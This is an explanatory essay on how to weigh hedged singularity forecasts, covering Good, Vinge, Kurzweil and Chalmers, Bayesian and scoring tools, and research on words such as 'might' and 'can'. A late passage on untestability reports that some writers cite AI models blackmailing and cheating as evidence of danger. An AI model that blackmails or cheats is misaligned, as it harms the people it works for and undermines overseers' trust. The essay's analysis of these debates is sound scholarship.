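# Hedged and untestable forecasts of a technological singularity: how to weigh them and how to judge the forecasters

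## The singularity and the kinds of forecast made about it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that human history changes abruptly. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify the historian Henry Adams as a forerunner of the idea. Adams began in 1904 with the doubling rate of coal extraction and eventually predicted that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in similar terms in the 1950s, according to his colleague Stan Ulam.

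"Singularity" loosely means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results, but strictly it means that speed and intelligence become infinite. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) uses an intermediate sense, an explosion of intelligence in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything reaches infinity.

### The argument

The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

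Chalmers breaks this into premises that a critic can attack one at a time:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

These premises imply that there will be AI++, also called superintelligence. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. The first needs separate support, which Chalmers draws partly from the idea that the brain is a machine that people will one day be able to simulate closely.

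Forecasts sometimes add a second mechanism, in which faster computers speed up the design of still faster ones. Suppose that the designers are themselves machines and need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids infinitely many doublings, but he thinks the process might still carry speed and intelligence far past the human level in a fairly short time.

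How quickly intelligence would increase depends on the kind of growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), which argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support, compares three cases. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where the growth rate itself keeps rising, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months. Only growth near the fast end of this range would look like a break in history to the people living through it.

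### Four forecasts and a bare "might"

The argument has no date in it. Forecasters have added dates in quite different ways, and the wording repays a close look.

Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He presented this and his other conclusions as mainly his own opinion, which he thought was all anyone could offer at the time. He hedged only about whether the machine would be built, and thought that once it existed, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His best-known line is that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He left out that proviso when he repeated the line in his conclusions.

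The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was more careful about time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He noted that enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Unlike Good's forecast, this one can also fail if the event comes too early. The event is also broader than Good's, because Vinge allowed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

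It is harder to tell how sure Vinge was. He conceded that "maybe it won't happen at all", in which case hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. Yet in the same section he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, and he called its coming an inevitable result of human competitiveness and the possibilities in technology. Fisher and Severini count him among those who believe in inevitability, as opposed to those, like Bostrom, who call a transformation likely. The text gives them good grounds, but Vinge's claim of inevitability depends on the singularity being possible.

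In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) set the date of the singularity at 2045, without giving a probability or a range. He based the date on projections of computing hardware. He expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That spending would add about 10²⁶ calculations per second of capacity each year, roughly his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so the capacity added each year would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence when he wrote. He chose this later date because he judged that matching human capacity in the early 2030s would not yet be a profound enough change to count as the singularity.

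The date's precision therefore depends partly on how Kurzweil defines the singularity. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, rebuilt his calculation and could not see why the events of the mid-2040s would disrupt human life if those of the early 2030s would not. Elsewhere in his book, Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and observers could argue for a long time about which year fits that description. He kept the date in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but the publisher's summary now describes the event as people connecting their brains directly with AI.

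Chalmers allows the most time of the four and is the most explicit about conditions. Each premise of his argument includes the words "absent defeaters" and a time phrase. "Before long", used for the arrival of AI, means within centuries, and "soon after", used for each later step, means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He rules out a broader definition that would cover anything that prevents a singularity, because it would make the forecast true whatever happened. In *The singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers (2012) again forecasts superintelligent systems within centuries unless certain specific conditions prevent them.

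He also gave a number, but only for the first premise, that there will be human-level AI. He put his confidence that it would come before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and said he would be surprised to see it by 2040.

Beside these, consider somebody who says "a singularity might happen" and leaves it there.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Strength | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine, then an explosion | By the end of the twentieth century | Above one-half | None on its arrival |
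| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Surprise if wrong | That it can happen at all |
| Kurzweil | Yearly new computing capacity a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | 2045 | Flat assertion | None stated |
| Chalmers | Superintelligence | Within centuries | "Will", on the strength of an argument | No disaster, disinclination or active prevention |
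| "A singularity might happen" | Left open | None | Unspecified | None stated |

The four named forecasters can contradict one another. I. J. Good thought a smarter-than-human machine was more likely than not by the end of 2000, whereas Vinge would have been surprised by one before 2005, so at most one of them had the odds right. The speaker in the last row contradicts neither Good nor Vinge.

Good's deadline has passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's is four years away and Kurzweil's is nineteen. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, while people direct and review the work.

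### Tools for weighing and scoring

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a singularity before 2100 thinks that is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. As odds, this credence is 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

Odds make it easy to see what evidence does. Write H for a claim and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule then reads:

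new odds on H = old odds on H × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however striking the evidence is.

A reader in 1965 might have a credence of 0.5 that a singularity will come some day, and think that if it does, there is a 0.6 chance it will come by the end of 2000. The century ends with no singularity. That outcome had a probability of 0.4 if a singularity is coming some day and 1 if it never is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4. The odds drop from 1 to 0.4, and the credence from 0.5 to about 0.29. A second reader also starts at 0.5 but spreads the possible dates over several centuries, giving only a 0.05 chance to the years up to 2000 if a singularity ever comes. For this reader the ratio is 0.95 and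 the credence falls to about 0.49. Both readers started with the same credence, but the first lowered it much more because they had expected a singularity sooner.

Good himself championed this way of reasoning. He maintained in the 1965 paper that every practical inference should take account of both the starting probability and the likelihoods, and recalled that very few statisticians had seemed to agree in 1950. He called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence", a phrase that other writers use for the amount of evidence behind a credence. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data. Under the rule, odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. But he gave no such calculation for his forecast of the ultraintelligent machine.

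Bayes' rule is used to weigh claims, while the simplest test of a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of fifty events and thirty-five happen, those forecasts are well calibrated, but if only twenty happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so it can't be used to judge a single one like Good's. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

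Scoring rules also reward forecasters for giving higher probabilities on days when the event happens than on days when it doesn't. The Brier score for one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across forecasts. Suppose Good's "more probable than not" meant 0.6. The machine he forecast was not built, so he scores 0.36. A contemporary who said 0.1 would score 0.01, and one who said 0.5 would score 0.25.

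The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. Good gave 0.4 to "no machine" and scores 0.92; the contemporary gave it 0.9 and scores 0.11. The gap, 0.81, is the natural logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.4, the likelihood ratio used to update our relative confidence in the two forecasters' views.

The two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. If the event does not occur, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. The choice of rule matters for singularity forecasts because many of them are either flat assertions or very small probabilities.

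Both rules are proper, so forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.7 probability and reports 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

These calculations require a probability and an outcome, and even Good's fairly plain sentence gives the probability only roughly. "More probable than not" fits anything from 0.51 to 0.99, and over that range his Brier score runs from 0.26 to 0.98. A bare "might" gives neither a probability nor a date. Anyone who wants to use such a forecast has to decide first what the hedge means, then how much weight the claim deserves as evidence, and finally how to judge the forecaster, perhaps long before anyone can know whether the forecast was right.

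## What "might" says, and what readers take it to say

### Four kinds of possibility

The sentence "a singularity might happen this century" can mean at least four things, depending on what the speaker thinks could have ruled out a singularity.

In its weakest sense, "might" means that a singularity is logically possible, so its description contains no contradiction. Almost any forecast meets this standard. Even the four-year series of doublings that ends in infinite speed does, because the sum is arithmetically sound.

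On a physical reading, "might" means that the laws of nature allow a singularity. They don't allow the infinite series, but they may allow a milder explosion. Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence, but not how far above that level a physical system can go or how fast it can get there.

On a technical reading, "might" means that engineers could bring about the singularity with the knowledge, materials and money available this century. Many things that break no law of physics will stay beyond engineers' reach for a long time. The date matters most on this reading, since neither logic nor physics changes from one century to the next.

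Usually, though, people who say that a singularity might happen are talking about what is known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* describes an epistemic possibility as a way the world may yet turn out to be, given some body of information. One of its examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet a person with neither a proof nor a counterexample can correctly say that it might be true and that it might be false. Likewise, a person can correctly say that a singularity might happen even if some undiscovered limit makes it physically impossible. Conversely, a singularity in 1990 may have been physically possible, but it is no longer an epistemic possibility, because everyone knows that it didn't happen.

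Confusing these readings leads to bad arguments. Vinge claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will. If "can" is technical, the claim is debatable but makes sense, because competitors who are able to build such machines will sooner or later build them. If "can" is epistemic, the claim can't be right, because present knowledge may be compatible both with a singularity and with there never being one, and both can't happen. More often, a speaker defends "a singularity might happen" by pointing out that the brain is a physical machine, which supports only the physical reading, and the listener concludes that engineers may be close.

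### What is known, and by whom

Linguists and philosophers have a standard account of the epistemic "might", which owes most to the linguist Angelika Kratzer. von Fintel and Gillies (2008), in *CIA Leaks*, call it "the canon". Let B be the set of all the ways the world could be that fit the relevant information. Then:

- "might p" is true if p holds in at least one member of B;
- "must p" is true if p holds in every member of B.

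Suppose the information leaves open only three possibilities: a singularity in the 2040s, one in the 2090s, and none at all. "A singularity might happen this century" is then true because of the first two, and "a singularity might not happen this century" is true because of the third, so the two sentences are consistent. To contradict the first sentence, a sceptic has to say that a singularity can't happen this century, which means claiming to know that it won't. Many people who think a singularity very improbable would not go that far, so they have to accept that it might happen.

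New information removes members from B, so the less people know, the more things "might" be true. It therefore matters whose information counts. Von Fintel and Gillies retell a case of Kratzer's in which a man is approaching two people. The one further away sees only his outline and says that he might be Fred. The nearer one can see that he is Martin and says that he can't be Fred. Kratzer holds that both speak truly, each relative to their own evidence. By that standard, somebody who has never read about computers can truly say that a singularity might happen, until they learn something that rules it out.

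The encyclopedia describes more demanding accounts. Katie says that Laura might be in the living room, and Julia, who knows that Laura flew to Hungary that morning, corrects her. Katie admits that she was wrong, which suggests that the listener's knowledge counts too. Asked whether the universe might expand forever, a lay person can sensibly answer that only a scientist would know, so sometimes the knowledge of a whole profession seems to count. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the hardest case. The mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and concludes that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading would have shown that the wreck was at least thirty miles further south. Hacking thought that the mate had said something false. Keith DeRose built this into his account in *Epistemic Possibilities* (1991), where a "might" claim also fails if a relevant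 inquiry open to the people concerned would rule the possibility out.

| Whose information counts | "A singularity might happen this century" is true if |
|---|---|
| The speaker's | The speaker knows nothing that rules it out |
| The speaker's and the listeners' | They could not rule it out by pooling what they know |
| A wider community's | No expert in the relevant fields can rule it out |
| A community's, plus what it could find out | No relevant inquiry open to those experts would rule it out either |

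The claims get stronger from the first row of the table to the last. In the first row, the speaker reports little more than their own ignorance. In the last, the speaker could be wrong today without anyone knowing, for instance if published measurements already implied a limit on computing that nobody had worked out. Even this claim is about the state of research and leaves open how probable a singularity is.

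A bare "might" on a web page doesn't show which row its author had in mind. *Might made right* (von Fintel and Gillies) argues that this is normal, and that a "might" with no further context doesn't refer to the knowledge of any single definite group. *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals* (Dowell 2011) defends the older idea that context does settle which group is meant.

The dispute matters in practice when we judge a "might" claim after learning the facts. The philosopher John MacFarlane imagines Sally saying that Joe might be in Boston. George replies that Joe can't be, because he just saw him in the hall. Sally would naturally answer that she was wrong, and would sound stilted if she insisted that what she said was true. Some philosophers conclude that a "might" claim is true or false relative to the person judging it, so it can be true for Sally before George replies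 and false for her afterwards.

von Fintel and Gillies answer with cases in which speakers stand their ground. Alex tells Billy that her keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing and asks why Alex said so. Alex replies that she never said they were there, only that they might be. In another case, someone glimpses a black face card as it goes into an envelope and says that it might be the King of Spades. Ten years later the envelope turns out to hold the Jack of Clubs, and it would be silly to call the old remark false. Knobe and Yalcin (2014) put cases of eavesdropping and retraction to ordinary speakers, and their data count against the idea that people call a "might" claim true only when it fits their own information.

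Any forecaster who has said only that a singularity might come by some date can give Alex's reply, but it isn't a complete defence. As von Fintel and Gillies point out, a speaker can deserve reproach for relying on bad assumptions even when the "might" claim was true. Somebody who said in 1965 that a singularity might come by 2000 said nothing false, but a critic can still ask what the speaker based the claim on.

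### "Might" as the expression of a state of mind

All these accounts treat "might" as a way of describing somebody's information. Seth Yalcin raised a problem for them in *Epistemic Modals* (2007). It is easy to suppose that it is raining and nobody knows it, but very hard to suppose that it is raining and it might not be raining. If "it might not be raining" just meant that somebody's information doesn't rule out dry weather, the two suppositions should be about equally easy. Similarly, a reader can imagine that a singularity will happen in 2045 and that nobody alive today knows this, but struggles to imagine that one will happen in 2045 and might not happen in 2045.

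Yalcin answers that a speaker who says "might p" expresses a state of mind that leaves p open, rather than describing that state, and invites the listener to share it. Sarah Moss developed a related view in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), in which what people believe and assert can itself be probabilistic. Roughly, to believe that p might be true is to have a credence in p above zero, and this belief can be knowledge without having to match some further fact about p.

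On the standard account, a critic should ask whether the relevant information really leaves a singularity open. On Yalcin's and Moss's views, the critic should ask whether it is reasonable to leave a singularity open or give it some credence. The practical difference is small for the bare forecast. Even Moss's view, which comes closest to assigning a number, implies only a probability above zero.

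### One ticket in a thousand

In his award lecture, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen gave an example that shows how little "might" conveys (Teigen, 2025, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*). He told a class of students about a lottery with 1,000 numbered tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one top prize of $1,000.

Someone who holds one of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery can truly say that they might win the top prize and that they might not. Their credence in winning is 0.001. If they held 999 tickets, it would be 0.999, and both statements would still be true. "Might" stops being correct only when they hold no tickets or learn the result. So a reader who hears that a singularity might happen, and knows nothing else about the speaker, can't tell whether the speaker's credence is closer to 0.001 or 0.999.

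"Might" also doesn't show how much the probability falls over a long argument. Suppose a speaker says "might" at each of Chalmers's three steps, from human-level AI to superintelligence. On the standard account, it follows that all three might happen. But if the speaker gives each step a probability of 0.1, given the steps before it, the probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as for the single lottery ticket. The speaker can use "might" for both the first step and the whole sequence. Possibilities that don't build on one another may not even be possible together. For example, ticket 12 might win the top prize and ticket 13 might win it, but they can't both win it.

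Teigen also asked the students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win …" with a natural number, and 80% wrote $1,000. When he changed "possible" to "almost impossible", they smiled and wrote $1,000 again. The two answers are consistent, because an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance is both possible and almost impossible. But when asked what was possible, most students passed over the $100 prizes, which were ten times as easy to win.

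### What listeners add

Countless things are compatible with what people know, so hardly anyone would bother to say "might" if it conveyed only its meaning on the standard account. When a speaker picks out one possibility, a listener who assumes that the speaker is being helpful will infer a reason for the choice. Von Fintel and Gillies likewise argue that a "might" claim expresses more than ignorance, because it highlights a possibility that people shouldn't ignore, and that speakers often have some positive evidence for it. The sentence can be true without this extra message, so the speaker can disown the message later, as Alex did with the keys.

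Conversely, listeners may infer from "might" that the speaker thinks a singularity is less than likely, since someone who thought it likely would presumably have said so. This inference can be wrong, because people also hedge to be polite. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews evidence that doctors sometimes call a tumour possibly malignant when they think it probably is, to soften the news. A hedge may therefore reflect tact, modesty or real doubt, and listeners have to guess which.

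Even professionals who work together can attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. The best-known example comes from Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said that he had in mind about a 65% chance of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the others who had worked on the estimate what they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This is an anecdote about one small group, but later studies support it. Teigen's review cites one in which readers took "not certain"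 to mean anything from 5% to 70%.

Several organisations have since assigned probability ranges to such words. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means 66–100% and "unlikely" 0–33%, while NATO uses 60–90% and 10–40%. Neither list includes "might", "can" or "could", though Teigen notes that IPCC reports use "can" and "could" repeatedly. Writers on the singularity have no agreed scale, so their readers are in roughly the same position as Kent's colleagues, except that they can't easily ask the writer what a word means.

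People agree much more about whether a hedge points towards or away from an event than about how probable it makes the event sound. "Possible" and "a chance" draw attention to the event happening, while "uncertain" and "doubtful" draw attention to it not happening. Teigen shows this by asking people to complete sentences. They complete "it is possible that oil prices will go up, because …" by writing about growing demand, and "it is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because …" by writing about new oil fields.

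People judge forecasters partly by whether their words point toward an event or away from it. In an early demonstration, Teigen described two economists. A says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and B says it is not quite certain that it will. Two-thirds of one group thought B had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked who was more right, and two-thirds chose A, whose words had suggested the lower probability to the first group. A forecaster who says a singularity might happen could be judged just as generously if one does.

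The choice of hedge also affects decisions. In an experiment described in Teigen's review, participants advised a patient about a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", though people take both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Of those who were given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. Readers can therefore treat a "might" as advice, even when its author meant only to admit ignorance.

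### "Can" and the top of the range

In a study that Teigen recalls in his lecture, people explaining why something is risky mentioned probability in fewer than 10–15% of cases. Their favourite word was "can", as when they said that mountain climbing is risky because "you can fall and be killed". Teigen wondered what sort of outcome people use the word to describe.

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, told participants in four experiments how some product characteristic varied and asked them to write natural sentences with "will" or "can". Told that laptop batteries last from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. People did the same for unwelcome outcomes. In a fifth experiment, however, people took "can" to imply that the outcome was probable, even though speakers had used it for the rarest results.

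Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) measured this for the word "possible" in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*. Fifty people recruited online saw bar charts of battery life, weight loss on a diet and the shrinkage of jeans, each with a peak in the middle. Depending on the product, 73–77% completed "it is possible that …" with the highest value on the chart, and 76–80% completed "it is certain that …" with the lowest. With the five values numbered from 1 to 5, the average choice was 4.40 for "possible" and 1.59 for "certain". The choice of word accounted for 78% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.78), a very large effect by the standards of psychology. In earlier experiments of this kind, only 5–10% of the batteries had lasted as long as the top value. Yet when 43 Norwegian students read that it was possible that a battery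 would last three hours, they thought the speaker meant a probability of 53% on average.

The possibility that speakers mean "*up to* 3.5 hours", which would be a safe prediction, doesn't explain why people put the probability so high. Most participants did attach "up to" to their "possible" sentences when the experimenters offered it. But Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, found that only a minority read such predictions as upper or lower limits, and that those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest.

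Climate forecasts show the same pattern. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, ran five experiments using graphs and statements about global warming, sea level and related topics. People used "can" for the highest values, however improbable, but believed that outcomes that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. The result held in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible". Juanchich and Sirota (2017), in *How much will the sea level rise?*, found that 59% of verbal predictions across four experiments named an extreme outcome, and that people's beliefs about climate change did not predict who would choose one. In one climate study, participants chose a rise of 45 cm, which occurred in 10% of the projections, as an example of what was "possible", then gave it a 50% chance.

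The preference for extremes depends on the wording. In the 2023 paper, Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British residents choose both the probability phrase and the value. Only 15% of the statements named an extreme. Most people predicted the middle of the range, though they still overestimated its probability. In later experiments, people judged extreme and middling predictions equally correct, but found the middling ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting.

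Singularity forecasts vary widely. In the growth models that Thorstad compares, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes anywhere from 350 years to under eighteen months. A writer who says that intelligence *could* increase a thousandfold in eighteen months has chosen an extreme of that range, as the participants did with batteries. Readers may well take the outcome to be fairly probable, especially if they never see the rest of the range.

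Experimenters could compare the 50% that people gave with the 10% on the chart, but there is no such data for singularities, so nobody can say how much a reader of "could" overestimates the chance of one. It is also unclear which end of a range of dates counts as the top. In one experiment that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people told a prospective landlord the highest rent a flat could fetch and a prospective tenant the lowest, so speakers seem to choose the end that matters to the listener. For an audience worried or excited about AI, that would be the earliest date, though these studies didn't test that. The terms that Teigen and colleagues list for 2018 also don't include "might". Readers probably treat it much like "may", but that is an inference.

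This effect may be stronger for harms than for benefits. Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports five experiments on cosmetics, drugs and other products, in which people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended good effects. If that extends beyond consumer products, "superintelligence could kill everyone" will sound more probable than "superintelligence could cure most diseases", regardless of how likely the speakers think each outcome is.

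### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Sceptics also hedge, usually by calling a singularity unlikely. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants.

In one study, 481 UK residents read forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 20% (24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility"), but the phrases otherwise had very different effects. Asked to choose a reason for the forecast, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of the other group. When participants imagined a scientist using the phrase in a round-table discussion, 48% thought the scientist who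 said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When asked to name an "unlikely" rise in sea level, 60% chose a value that appeared in none of the models on the graph they were shown.

A round table may invite people to imagine an argument, so Juanchich and colleagues also used newspaper headlines. They asked 414 people how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with each forecast. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, "a small possibility" beat "unlikely" by 1.17 standard deviations, a very large effect. For a forecast of lower rainfall in Africa the gap was only 0.21, which is small. A further experiment gave 802 people one of four statements about the chance of 3 °C of global warming, all attributed to the IPCC:

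| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Participants who focused on the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

The wording accounted for about 11% of the variation in perceived agreement but made no difference to how concerned people were.

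Two people who both give a singularity this century a credence of 0.2 could therefore sound like opponents. If one calls it unlikely and the other says there is a small probability of one, readers may place the first among the dissenters and the second in the mainstream. How strongly they would do so is hard to say, because the participants were members of the British public judging a science in which they could assume a good deal of agreement, and forecasters of the singularity have no body like the IPCC to speak for them. The effect also depended on what people already believed. In an experiment with 873 people, "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement about temperatures when the projected warming was below what participants themselves expected, but had little or no effect when it was above. A singularity lies far beyond what many readers expect, so the choice between the two phrases may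 hardly matter to them. It is more likely to matter to readers who already expect one, and who may take "unlikely" as a sign that the speaker disagrees with most forecasters.

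## What makes a singularity forecast untestable, and what a hedge adds

Critics call singularity forecasts untestable for several quite different reasons, and some of these faults are much easier to fix than others.

### Five ways to be untestable

The simplest thing that makes a singularity forecast untestable is the lack of a date. If someone says only that a singularity will happen eventually, no number of years without one can prove them wrong.

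A date can also be too far off to be useful. Chalmers expects superintelligence within centuries, so nobody alive today is likely to see his deadline pass. This problem shrinks as the date approaches. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 was thirty-seven years away when he wrote and is now four. Whether a date is too far off also depends on what people need the answer for. A historian can wait until 2045 to check Kurzweil's forecast, but a government that has to decide on AI regulation next year can't.

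Vague terms can make a forecast untestable even when its date is near. Two honest people could disagree at the start of 2046 about whether Kurzweil's irreversible transformation of human life had happened. They could already disagree about whether the AI systems of 2026 are the start of an intelligence explosion or just better tools. Forecasters can avoid this by agreeing on a test and a judge in advance.

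Some outcomes would leave nobody to check the forecast. The philosopher of religion John Hick (1960), in *Theology and Verification*, imagined a geologist who predicts that ice will cover the earth in 15 million years. Suppose it does, but humanity has died out in the meantime. Hick thought ordinary usage allows us to say either that the prediction has been verified or that it hasn't, and he chose to use "verify" only for something that people do. The obvious example in AI is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is a superintelligent machine. The only direct test of this claim is to build the machine, and although survivors could refute the claim, nobody would be left to confirm it.

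Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the book's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about AI systems that precede superintelligence, and its defenders can explain away whatever those systems do. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They also have a stake in the matter, since they run an AI company that critics say will help to destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating by AI models as evidence for their theory, but say that a model's friendly talk is weak evidence against it, because developers trained the model to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would discount a colleague's home-made cookies as evidence of goodwill, since a poisoner might bring cookies too.

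The complaint is partly right. If misbehaviour supports a theory, good behaviour must count against it at least a little. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in some test if the theory is true, and a 5% chance if a rival theory is true. Misbehaviour then doubles the odds in favour of the theory, while good behaviour multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat misbehaviour as strong evidence for the theory and good behaviour as weak evidence against it without contradicting themselves. But weak evidence adds up, and with these numbers good behaviour in thirteen independent tests would halve the odds.

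Finally, some writers define the singularity as the point beyond which prediction fails. Vinge described it as a point where people must discard their old models of the world. A forecaster who says only that life after that point will be unpredictable can claim almost any later world as a success. A forecast of when the singularity will arrive can still be testable under this definition, and Vinge gave dates for it. But anyone who adopts the definition will find it hard to then describe life afterwards.

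### Claims that only success can settle

An undated forecast has the same logical form as "There is a non-white swan," a kind of statement that the philosopher of science Karl Popper made famous. One black swan would prove that statement, but no number of white swans would refute it, because there may always be a black one elsewhere. By contrast, "All swans are white" is falsifiable, because a single black swan would refute it, though no number of white swans would prove it.

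In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) compared universal statements, such as "all ravens are black", with existential ones, such as "there are non-black ravens". Observing one non-black raven would refute the first statement and verify the second. But neither statement is limited to a particular region or period, and nobody can search the whole world, past and future, to make sure that no such raven exists. Popper counted a statement as scientific only if observation could refute it. Laws of nature qualify because they forbid things. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. He classed bare claims that something exists as metaphysical because they forbid nothing that anyone could observe.

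"A singularity will happen" is a claim of this kind about the future, since it means that one will happen in some year. A singularity would prove it, but no number of years without one could refute it. Adding "by 2045" makes the claim refutable, because people can check every year through 2045.

Popper made an exception for existence claims that belong to a larger theory. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The claim that element 72 exists was no guide by itself, but chemists could use Bohr's theory to work out what to look for. People might likewise use a theory of how machines improve one another to work out what to expect in the years before a singularity.

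Hick noticed the same one-sidedness in claims about religion. His simple example is the claim that the digits of pi include three sevens in a row. Someone calculating the digits could confirm the claim by finding them, but no stretch of digits without them would refute it. His more serious example is life after death. People will find out when they die if there is an afterlife, but nobody will ever find out if there isn't.

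Hick illustrated this with two men travelling along a road. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same things to happen on the way, so they can't settle their disagreement during the journey, but when they turn the last corner they will find out who was right. Hick concluded that they disagree about a fact. Two people could likewise expect the same progress in AI for the next thirty years and still disagree about whether a singularity will ever come.

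An undated singularity forecast is harder to refute than the parable suggests. Hick's road has a last corner, where even the sceptic could learn that he was right. Only extinction could show that an undated forecast was wrong, and nobody would be left to learn it.

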